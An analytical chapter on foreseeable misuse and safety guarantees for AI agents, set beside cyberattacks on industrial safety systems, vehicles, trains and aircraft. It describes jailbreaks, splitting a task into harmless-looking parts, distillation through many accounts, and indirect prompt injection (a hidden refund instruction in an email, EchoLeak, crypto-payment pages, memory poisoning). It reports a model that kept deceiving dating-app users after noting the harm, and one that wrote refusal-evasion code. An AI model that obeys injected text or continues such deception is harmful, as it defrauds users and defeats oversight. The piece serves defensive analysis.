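A small child might pick up a parent's phone, open the retailer's chat window and tap the button that cancels an order. Every definition of foreseeable misuse covers this. Guide 51 explicitly mentions children, and CEN/CENELEC's *Child Safety* (2009), a guide from the European standards bodies, covers foreseeable use and misuse within children's normal behaviour. It includes products that are not designed for children but that they can easily reach, such as a phone on a kitchen table. The retailer cannot defend itself by saying that its terms require users to be adults.

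Suppose a teenager copies a jailbreak from a forum and gets the agent to produce something it should refuse. The teenager acts on purpose, so this isn't an error. Under ISO 14971's note on intentional misuse, a medical device maker would include the act in its analysis, while a car maker could probably exclude it under ISO 21448 as feature abuse. Under the machinery note of December 2024, the answer would depend on both whether the act was predictable and whether it was illegal, and copying a text in breach of a shop's terms of use is usually not a crime. The AI Act's definition fits the teenager quite well, because anyone can predict that people will try a jailbreak once it is on a public forum. The European guide's definition of a child runs up to the age of 14, so it would cover a thirteen-year-old, and trying out something from a forum is fairly normal at that age.

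A criminal who spends a month getting the agent to help with a cyberattack is a harder case. The rules for machines and connected products address tampering that endangers people who use the product or stand near it. The criminal also tampers with the product, by getting around its safeguards, but then uses the answer against someone who has never seen the product. The Machinery Regulation's "hazardous situation" does not describe that victim's position. The Code of Practice comes closest to covering the case, if the help is serious enough to contribute to a systemic risk. A victim who sued under the Product Liability Directive would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage, despite what the criminal did in between.

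The last case is an email to the retailer with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. This is much closer to IEC 61508's malevolent or unauthorised action, and to Article 15's attempt by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs, than to foreseeable misuse, because the sender is not using the product and the retailer is using it as intended. But Article 15 doesn't apply to an agent that isn't high-risk. The retailer also can't use the Product Liability Directive to recover the money from the model's supplier, because the retailer is a company and has lost only money. Its protection comes from its contract with the provider and its own precautions, such as the refund limit in the payment software.

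### Whether a jailbreak is foreseeable misuse

People who want the provider to be responsible for jailbreaks can argue from the definitions of foreseeable misuse, which depend on whether behaviour is predictable. It is highly predictable that some users of a popular chatbot will try to get round its safeguards. ISO 14971 accepts that misuse can be intentional, and the Machinery Regulation applies the word "foreseeable" to malicious attempts, so EU lawmakers evidently think malice can be foreseen. A practical argument is that the provider can repair a safeguard for every user at once, while the victim of a cyberattack can do nothing about the model that helped the attacker.

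By contrast, a long tradition leaves deliberate crimes by third parties to security rules and the criminal law. People predictably use kitchen knives in assaults, but safety standards don't require a knife that cannot stab anyone. The law punishes the attacker instead. Otherwise, makers of general-purpose tools would have to withdraw or restrict them, which would hurt honest users, such as the network administrator whose request looks just like an attacker's.

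Deliberate attacks are also hard to fit into risk assessment, because Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer can estimate how often patients share lancets meant for one person, which is Johner Institute's example of foreseeable misuse by patients. It has no comparable record for a jailbreak that nobody has written yet. Foreseeing that somebody will attack is much easier than foreseeing how. Johner Institute distinguishes between failing to anticipate something and dismissing it as unforeseeable. A provider that has never seen a particular attack could honestly say that it failed to anticipate the attack, but not that the attack was unforeseeable.

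A lock is a better comparison than a knife. A knife that cuts a person is doing what knives do, and its maker never promised otherwise. A provider that advertises safeguards has promised that its model will refuse certain requests, so a jailbreak defeats something the provider built and relied on in its safety argument. Buyers likewise expect a lock to resist some tampering, but they don't blame the maker when a skilled burglar with good tools gets through after an hour.

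On this view, the copied jailbreak counts as foreseeable misuse. It is public, so the provider can find it, test against it and block it. A provider that has not done so within a reasonable time has no better excuse than a manufacturer that ignores complaints about its product. The analysis should also cover the criminal's month-long campaign, as IEC 61508 already requires for any reasonably foreseeable attack on an electronic safety system. But having to consider attackers does not oblige a provider to stop all of them, and it could reasonably promise only to withstand a stated amount of effort.

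The laws require protection that is "appropriate" or "sufficiently robust", and leave standards, regulators and courts to decide how much is enough. So a provider can no longer defend A1, the assumption that users do not try to defeat the safeguards, as reasonable for the general public, but the legal texts don't specify how strong its guarantee must be without A1.

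## Cyberattacks on safety systems that trusted their surroundings

EU law began to treat malicious attacks as foreseeable after several incidents in which people interfered with safety equipment designed mainly for accidents. The best-documented incident took place in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Intruders put malware, now usually called Triton, into the plant's safety instrumented system. The controllers in this system are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they automatically shut the process down if they detect dangerous pressures or temperatures.

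### What the controllers needed from the plant

Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were Triconex units from the French company Schneider Electric. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how they guard against faults. Three processors run the same program and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service, so an electrical disturbance in a single processor cannot cause a wrong decision.

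The controllers had much less protection against someone who changed their program. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that the protocol for programming them requires no authentication or encryption, although a plant can restrict which machines may connect. Schneider Electric relied instead on instructions to the plant's owner, which ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) lists. The owner should keep the controllers in locked cabinets on an isolated network, connect the engineers' programming computers only to that network, and never leave a controller's key switch in the "PROGRAM" position.

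These instructions are the assumption A in the controller's contract. They all concern one known company, much like A2 in the retailer's case (that the integrator uses the model for its declared purpose). But Dragos reports that many plants connect their safety controllers to the ordinary control network to save wiring and give operators useful data, and that some operators don't know about all their connections.

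### Two shutdowns

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the intrusion from public reports. The intruders entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall. Around 29 May they used an administrator's stolen login to reach an engineering workstation with access to the safety controllers. According to E&E News, which interviewed people involved in the investigation, they could overwrite only the controllers whose keys someone had left in program mode.

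On 2 June they accidentally shut down one controller, which stopped production. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests, took the controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant blamed a mechanical failure and restarted after a week. On 4 August six controllers shut the plant down again, this time for ten days, and investigators found the malware.

Idaho National Laboratory says the whole facility stopped and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. Those claims are hard to reconcile, since E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or about $250 million every ten days. E&E News also says that only part of the complex went offline, so the true cost is uncertain.

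The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. A check that compared the program across the redundant processors failed, and the controllers went into their safe state. The redundancy caught the attack only because the attackers had made a mistake. Three processors running the same malicious program without the bugs would presumably have passed the check.

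US prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical* announces charges, which no court has tested, against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute.

Analysts disagree somewhat about how close the plant came to disaster. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) relayed ICS-CERT's point that a degraded safety system does not make a healthy process malfunction, though the malware could do great damage if combined with an attack on the process. Dragos considered such an attack much harder than forcing a shutdown, because it takes detailed knowledge of the plant. However, E&E News reports that the intruders had also breached the plant's control system, so they may have had access to both systems.

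### What the investigators learned

Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the August response, told a conference in 2019 that the June investigation had been too narrow and had missed a chance to find the attackers (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 signs of the intrusion from before the August shutdown, 14 of which staff had a good chance of noticing. It estimates that following them up could have cut the time to understand the attack to less than ten days. This is probably optimistic, because analysts who know what to look for find such signs more easily than staff did at the time.

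In June, the plant's engineers replaced the suspect part, tested the rest and restarted, which would have been a reasonable response to a random fault. But an intruder who is still on the network can correct their mistake and try again, as these intruders did for two months. Even after the plant discovered them, they intercepted login codes to keep their access when staff changed the passwords. The FBI says they later got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

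ICS-CERT and Schneider Electric found two flaws in the controller's firmware (the software built into the device), so the component was at fault as well as the owner, who had not followed the instructions. Dragos had earlier reported that the malware exploited no flaw in Schneider Electric's product. Schneider Electric released a corrected version in June 2018, ten months after the second shutdown, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that older, vulnerable controllers were still in use. Newer models check the identity of whoever connects to them, which weakens the contract's assumption (A) about the owner's network and makes safety depend more on the controller.

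### Cars, trains and aircraft

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system's cellular connection and cut the transmission. The car's designers had assumed that messages on its internal network came from the car's own parts working as intended. Anyone with enough skill could break that assumption over the mobile operator's network. The researchers had alerted Chrysler roughly nine months earlier. Within days of Greenberg's article, the operator blocked the route into the cars, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software update that had to be installed car by car.

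Polish trains have an emergency signal called radio-stop that makes every train within range brake. The railway assumed that only people who had seen a danger would send it. In August 2023 false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, and Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that anyone with a simple walkie-talkie could apparently send one. Police arrested suspects, including one of their own officers, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Officials planned to fix the problem by switching to GSM-R, an encrypted digital railway radio, and at the time expected to finish by 2025.

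The false signals put no passengers in danger, according to the railway operator in TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. A Polish transport security expert points out in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that radio-stop can only brake a train. A designer who fears accidents has good reason to make such a signal easy to send, because a needless stop does little harm and a missed one could kill people. But this also lets a malicious person stop trains at will.

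American freight trains have a radio link between the locomotive and a device on the last car, which reports on the rear of the train and can apply the brakes there. In July 2025 CISA warned that the link protects its messages only with a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect messages damaged by radio noise. An attacker can calculate the right checksum for a false message, so someone within radio range could command the brakes. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says that no software fix is planned. Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw as Rail Industry Plans*, a summary by a news aggregator, says that a researcher first reported the flaw in 2012 and that the railroads intend to bring in a replacement by 2027.

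Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, that uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to tell pilots to climb or descend. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* calls it the last line of defence against mid-air collisions. In January 2025, CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* listed its fault as reliance on untrusted inputs. One attack makes nonexistent aircraft appear on pilots' displays and might trigger needless avoidance manoeuvres. Another imitates a ground station and turns off the avoidance instructions. The second affects only transponders built to older standards, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025), so airlines can fix it by replacing equipment, but CISA's advisory offered no fix for the first. Shift5, a company that sells security products for aircraft, says there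 is no sign that anyone has used either attack outside research. It also says both require sophisticated means and very specific conditions.

### Standards and hazard analysis that include intruders

Engineers have responded partly by writing standards that assign security duties to named parties. A committee of the International Society of Automation began work on the IEC 62443 series in the early 2000s, well before Triton. The series gives separate duties to the owner of a plant, the firm that integrates its systems and the supplier of each product, and these duties work like the assumptions and guarantees of neighbouring components. Plants also divide their networks into zones and control the connections between them. The standard's numbered levels indicate how strong an attacker a system should withstand. ICS-CERT notes that the newer Triconex controllers comply with IEC 62443.

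ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles from concept to scrapping. It therefore includes much of what ISO 21448, the driving-function standard, leaves out. Its risk assessment relies on engineers' judgment of how feasible an attack is, instead of the part failure rates used in an ordinary safety assessment.

Other engineers have extended hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method called STPA from her theory that accidents are failures of control. The control structure she describes includes the people and organisations that develop and operate a system, and the operating process is only a small part of it. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then looks for control actions that could lead to them, such as a shutdown that comes too late or not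 at all, and then for the causes of each.

In 2013 William Young and Leveson extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. The analyst starts from the same losses and control actions but also asks how someone could cause the unsafe action deliberately. For Petro Rabigh, the unsafe action would be "the controller doesn't shut the plant down when the pressure is too high". A conventional list of causes includes a failed sensor and a programming error. STPA-Sec adds an intruder who replaces the program, so the analyst also examines the key switch, the firewall and the supplier's access to the controllers. The analyst doesn't have to guess how likely the intruder is, but the result is a list of conditions to enforce, with no estimate of the remaining risk and no proof that the list is complete.

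### A safety claim before and after

The safety case has to state and support that remaining risk. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) examines how considering security changes an existing safety case. The case needs new arguments about who could have tampered with parts on their way to the plant, and about attacks after installation, which will change over the years. Security measures can also conflict with safety. Dragos gives the example of older safety controllers. They had built-in accounts that owners could not remove, so that engineers could always get in during an emergency, but intruders could use those accounts too.

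The arithmetic of a simple claim shows how much an attacker changes. Suppose a safety case claims that the controller will fail to shut the plant down at most once in 1,000 times when a shutdown is needed. Each processor gives the wrong answer with probability p = 0.01, and two of the three must be wrong for the vote to fail. If their faults are independent, the probability of failure is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

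or about one in 3,400, which supports the claim comfortably. Now let q be the probability that an intruder has replaced the program in all three processors when the shutdown is needed. The probability of failure becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.0003

and stays below one in 1,000 only if q is below about 0.0007, or one in 1,400. Better processors would barely help. Evidence about q has to come from the plant's network, its key log and its staff.

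This formula still underestimates the accident rate, because it treats the intrusion and the dangerous pressure as unrelated events. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, the original figures imply an accident about once in 33,000 years. But an intruder who also controls the process can disable the safety system and then raise the pressure. Ignoring relief valves and other separate protection, accidents then happen at least as often as intruders do this. If that is once in 1,000 years, accidents are about 33 times as frequent as the safety case implies.

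The claims also have to change. Because an intruder could alter the controller's program, the plant has to show that the controller still holds the approved version, not only that it did at installation. For example, the plant could regularly compare the program with a stored copy and treat each unexplained shutdown as a possible intrusion until somebody has ruled that out. This evidence goes out of date and needs renewing, unlike most test results for a processor.

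### What carries over to AI models

A model's safeguards become targets, as the plant's did at Petro Rabigh. Someone who wants the retailer's agent to help with a cyberattack has to get past its refusals, so they will study them. A provider that sees a single strange harmful answer and blames the model's randomness could be repeating the plant's mistake of June 2017. Attackers can also exploit a safeguard that errs on the side of stopping, as happened with the Polish trains. A stranger who can't get a refund from the agent might still send messages that trip its classifier and delay a real customer's case.

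Layers of AI safeguards can share weaknesses, just as the three processors ran the same program. Plants compensate by adding a different kind of protection, such as a relief valve that pressure forces open regardless of what any computer does. The retailer's refund limit protects G2 (no refund outside policy) in the same way, but the retailer has no equivalent protection for G1 (no substantial help with a serious cyberattack).

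The Canadian agency's reassurance does not apply to G1. An intruder who disables a plant's safety system still has to make the process dangerous, while a person who gets past a model's safeguards usually gets the harmful answer in the same reply.

A public AI model also has far more possible attackers than a refinery's safety controllers. Few people can get near the controllers, and the Triton intruders needed about three months inside the company's networks. Dragos stresses that every plant's safety system is configured differently, so adapting the attack to another plant would take a lot of new work. Millions of people can write to a public model, and an attack that works for one of them may work for all. The Polish radio network is a closer comparison, although its attackers had to be within a few kilometres of a train.

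AI providers have a big advantage in speed. Owners of safety controllers were still running vulnerable versions more than four years after Triton, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can retrain a classifier and use it to protect every customer within days. Similarly, in the Jeep repair, the mobile operator could block the attack centrally, while the cars needed individual updates. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download loses this advantage because it can't update other people's copies.

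Fast repair also depends on fast discovery. Petro Rabigh's first shutdown was a conspicuous warning, but no one found the intruders until after a second one. A successful jailbreak doesn't shut anything down, so the provider has to find it in its own logs or hear about it from someone else.

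## Customers who sign up in order to misuse the model

Providers search their logs for misuse, and some publish what they find. OpenAI has issued threat reports since early 2024, and Anthropic issues similar ones. The reports describe customers whom the company caught and banned, so they can be used to test A2, the assumption that the integrator uses the model for the purpose it declared. If a customer uses the provider's own tools directly, A2 covers whatever purpose that customer claims.

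The provider can monitor an integrator's account, but many customers in the reports got around this by using honest companies' accounts or by spreading their requests over thousands of accounts. A2 had looked like the hardest of the retailer's assumptions to break unnoticed because of this monitoring.

The reports are good evidence that such customers exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the company's most notable and novel cases, and Anthropic warns that they aren't typical. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counts 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught nine in ten such accounts, about 90 escaped, but if it caught one in ten, about 7,500 did, and we can't tell from the count which is closer. AI companies also have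 an interest in reporting misuse, since catching spies is good for their reputation and accusing a foreign competitor of theft may help to get that competitor restricted.

### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while the human operators spent a few minutes at a time approving the next stage. Claude also slowed the operators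 down, because it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive tests, which it could hardly check. The persistence of the activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked before anyone noticed.

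### Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts

The group's software broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network for weaknesses or testing a login. Real security firms send the same requests every day, and Anthropic says each task looked legitimate on its own.

Attackers are much harder to detect when a provider judges one request at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, an attack has five steps, and an attacker is five times as likely as an ordinary customer to ask for help with any one of them. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about one in 2,000, so a provider that blocked the account would almost always be wrong. If one account asks for help with all five steps, and the requests are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125. The probability is then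 about 24%, which is high enough to justify a closer look. The real figure would be lower, because professionals who test companies' defences also need all five steps. But if the attacker sends each request from a different account, the probability for each account stays at about one in 2,000.

The retailer's contract has the same weakness because it treats each conversation as a separate run. G1 (no substantial help with a serious cyberattack) can therefore hold in each of the five conversations while the attacker gets substantial help from them together. A provider can lengthen the run to cover an account's whole history, but a single hostile message then puts much more of the agent's work outside the contract. OpenAI says it has improved the way its safeguards handle context across conversations for GPT-6 Astra, a model it began to release in September 2026.

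Attackers also divide work among models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups OpenAI disrupts do this increasingly often. One AI platform, for example, served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked the platform's request for help with a grant application, which proposed research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developers had written software that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned their accounts, the developers returned and extended the software. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote much of the new code because they described it as a remedy for excessive refusals.

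Each provider can keep its own promise in a case like this. But if each promises only that its own model will give little help, nothing limits the total help a customer can get from several models. A provider can't see the requests that go to its competitors, although companies do share warning signs with one another after an investigation.

### Extortion and theft on other people's accounts

In 2026 Anthropic banned several people whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. These people took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also stole API keys from several victims. Software sends an API key with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill, and anyone who copies the key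 can use the account. The banned users used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a large-scale extortion operation run through Claude Code.

One person can now run a large hacking campaign with AI tools. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, using only stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and says the activist got inside at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a particular political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen records.

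Neither the activist nor the extortionists had to make any claim about their identity, because a valid key identifies the sender as its owner. The activist also switched between keys to blend in with the owners' own requests. Anthropic doesn't say what exposed either operation, but says it banned the accounts linked to the ShinyHunters suspects and worked with the authorities and the victims.

If a thief copied the retailer's key, A2 as worded would still be true, because the retailer would still be using the model for refunds. To cover the thief, the provider would have to assume that all traffic on the retailer's account serves the declared purpose. The retailer could then meet that assumption only by guarding its key, as a plant owner has to guard the key switches on its safety controllers. A thief's requests would be harder to notice on a software company's account, where ordinary traffic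 is full of code, than on the retailer's.

Criminals have built a market around stolen access. Anthropic describes one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### An integrator with a hidden purpose

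A Chinese app studio built and ran more than 20 dating apps on Claude and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, which had chatted with at least 25,000 people. Customers paid for messages beyond a quota. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow customers on social media so that the apps seemed authentic.

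The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, whose users know they are talking to software. No single exchange revealed the deception, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm while reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway.

The same words would have been harmless in an honest app, so a classifier that read only the conversations could not have distinguished the studio's apps from honest ones. The evidence was in the studio's advertising, which no test of the model would examine. Most of the studio's accounts ran through Chinese reseller networks, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts with general checks for account abuse. Anthropic banned the accounts of the studio and its employees, and passed details to Apple, Google and other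 AI companies. Anthropic measured a two-week period, but the apps may have run for much longer.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but providers forbid customers to do it without permission. In the reports, customers who distilled models without permission most wanted the model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, because these are especially useful for training and providers usually hide them.

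A request sent for copying can look completely ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. It becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Dividing the reported requests by the reported accounts shows how little each account may have to do:

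| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

The first three rows use Anthropic's figures and its attributions to Chinese companies. An account that sends 850 requests a day might stand out, although a busy coding agent can send that many. An ordinary user might send six a day, and the Moonshot requests did come from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions that people had asked its own model, Kimi, showed those people Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

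On 1 July, OpenAI first saw signs of the campaign in the last row. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into revealing protected reasoning and did not break into any database. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the flaw. It linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out, published no technical evidence for this. There is better evidence for the flaw, since outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI in August.

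Copying a model matters for safety because the provider's guarantee doesn't cover the copy, which can learn dangerous skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says its experiments found that a copy can gain such skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology or hacking. Both companies also lose business to cheap copies, which gives them a commercial motive for making this argument but doesn't show that it is wrong.

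The defences seem to be improving. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports internal tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Human attackers with months to try might do better. OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

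### Checking who the customer is

Providers can try to make A2 checkable by finding out who their customers are. Anthropic may demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gives only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI is also stricter with accounts it considers risky.

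If vetting in the invented example cuts the share of accounts that belong to attackers from one in 10,000 to one in a million, an account that asks for help with all five steps has only about a 0.3% chance of being hostile. The provider can therefore let a vetted security tester do things it would investigate if a stranger did them. Verification also makes it harder to split the steps across accounts, because each extra account needs another identity.

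Anthropic came to favour vetting users for biological work after its classifiers proved insufficient. In two cases its biological classifier largely let through work on venoms and toxins that could have produced either medicines or poisons. This was deliberate, because the classifier aims to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and researchers have good reasons to study toxins. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

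Customers who give their real identity may still intend to misuse the model. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he or she was also extorting. A vetting programme could easily have counted those rewards in the applicant's favour. In an espionage case, Anthropic identified two of the operators as university students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

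A dishonest organization can employ honest staff. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. If any of them had applied for an account, an identity check would have found a real person with a real job.

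Criminals also beat the checks directly. One group that attacked about thirty AI companies had automated opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their sessions. Criminals who use stolen API keys don't have to pass a check, because the keys' owners have already passed any that was required.

Vetting also burdens honest customers. A security researcher without an employer or a published record may struggle to qualify, and those who don't qualify have to work under the general safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

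Identity checks are also of limited use without records of what the customer does. Some business customers use Claude under zero data retention, which means nobody stores the content of their requests. Companies with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but the platform behind the chikungunya request used such a service to hide its traffic. Even if the provider had verified the customer's name, it would have had no record of past requests to compare with the declared purpose.

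## Attackers who reach the model through content it reads

The customers in the threat reports had their own accounts or used stolen ones, so the provider could at least shut the accounts down. An attacker using indirect prompt injection doesn't need an account. They put instructions in a web page, email or document and wait for somebody else's agent to read it. The guarantee can therefore fail even when the provider, the integrator and the user all meet their obligations.

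### A refund from a stranger's email

Suppose a customer of the online retailer is waiting for a $40 lamp that is three days late. The retailer's policy allows a refund in store credit once a parcel is ten days late, and its payment software blocks refunds above $50. The customer gets an email that looks like a delay notice from the courier, but a stranger has hidden text in it meant for AI agents.

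1. The customer forwards the notice to the retailer and asks where the lamp is.
2. The retailer's software gives the model three texts together: the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's question and the notice.
3. The model mistakes the hidden text for an instruction. It treats the parcel as lost and requests a $40 credit for an email address in the notice.
4. The payment software compares $40 with the limit and issues the credit.
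5. The agent tells the customer that the lamp is on its way, which is true.

G2 (no refund outside policy) has failed, even though the provider supplied the model it described, the retailer used it for refunds as A2 requires, and the customer met A1 by not trying to defeat any safeguard. Only A3, the assumption that text the agent reads is information and not commands, is false. The stranger who violated it never accepted any terms of use. Criminal law still applies, but someone must identify the sender before it can be enforced.

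The retailer could have made this attack pointless by paying credit only into the account of the customer who placed the order. It would have had to think of that beforehand, and an attacker could still use hidden text to request something else, such as the customer's home address.

### From Bing Chat to Microsoft 365 Copilot

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first most researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to use the product. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and their own applications built on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user let Bing Chat read the web page they had open, hidden text on the page could redirect the model. The text could often just state a goal, and the model would work out how to pursue it. Greshake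 and colleagues also predicted that an email assistant might forward a hostile message to other assistants, spreading it like a computer worm.

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using emails and files they can access. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the security company Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could extract confidential company data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The leak happened when they later asked Copilot an ordinary work question and it retrieved the email while answering.

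The attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed links from Copilot's answers, and a list of the only websites the user's browser could contact. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that could pass data on to other sites. Similarly, in the car immobiliser that Bartocci and colleagues studied, the secret key escapes by a route that runs partly outside the component.

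Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security reported it, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. So EchoLeak shows that the attack worked against a product with at least three safeguards, but not how often criminals attempt such attacks.

### Attempts found in 2026

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches of public websites for injections by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched archives of two to three billion web pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some of the other injections were pranks, such as a request that the AI write like a bird. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects organised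 tooling. The risk is hard to judge from the 32% rise without the number of malicious pages, and Google's search did not cover email, the retailer's main concern.

Some attackers clearly wanted money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page with complete instructions for a $5,000 payment. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported websites that told AI agents to pay a small fee in cryptocurrency. It tested an agent with 26 models in an isolated environment, and four of the models paid, including two of Google's Gemini models (SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). The attacker's account had received some money, but no payment matched the fee, so there is no sign that a real agent paid.

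Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose fees of $1 to $5 to stay below agents' spending limits. The retailer's refund limit has the same weakness. If 500 hostile messages each obtain a $40 credit, the retailer loses $20,000 without exceeding its $50 limit. A daily cap on total credits would stop this, but honest customers would have to wait once the attacker used it up.

Hidden text can also affect later conversations. In August 2026 Forcepoint demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant that remembers facts between sessions. The assistant read a web page with hidden text, stored a fake travel company as a trusted fact, and later recommended the company (ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*). If the retailer's agent had such a memory, the retailer could no longer treat each conversation as a separate run. These demonstrations are becoming frequent, and Constantin (2026) counts four research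 teams that broke AI agents within ten days that summer (*AI agent security*).

### Official advice

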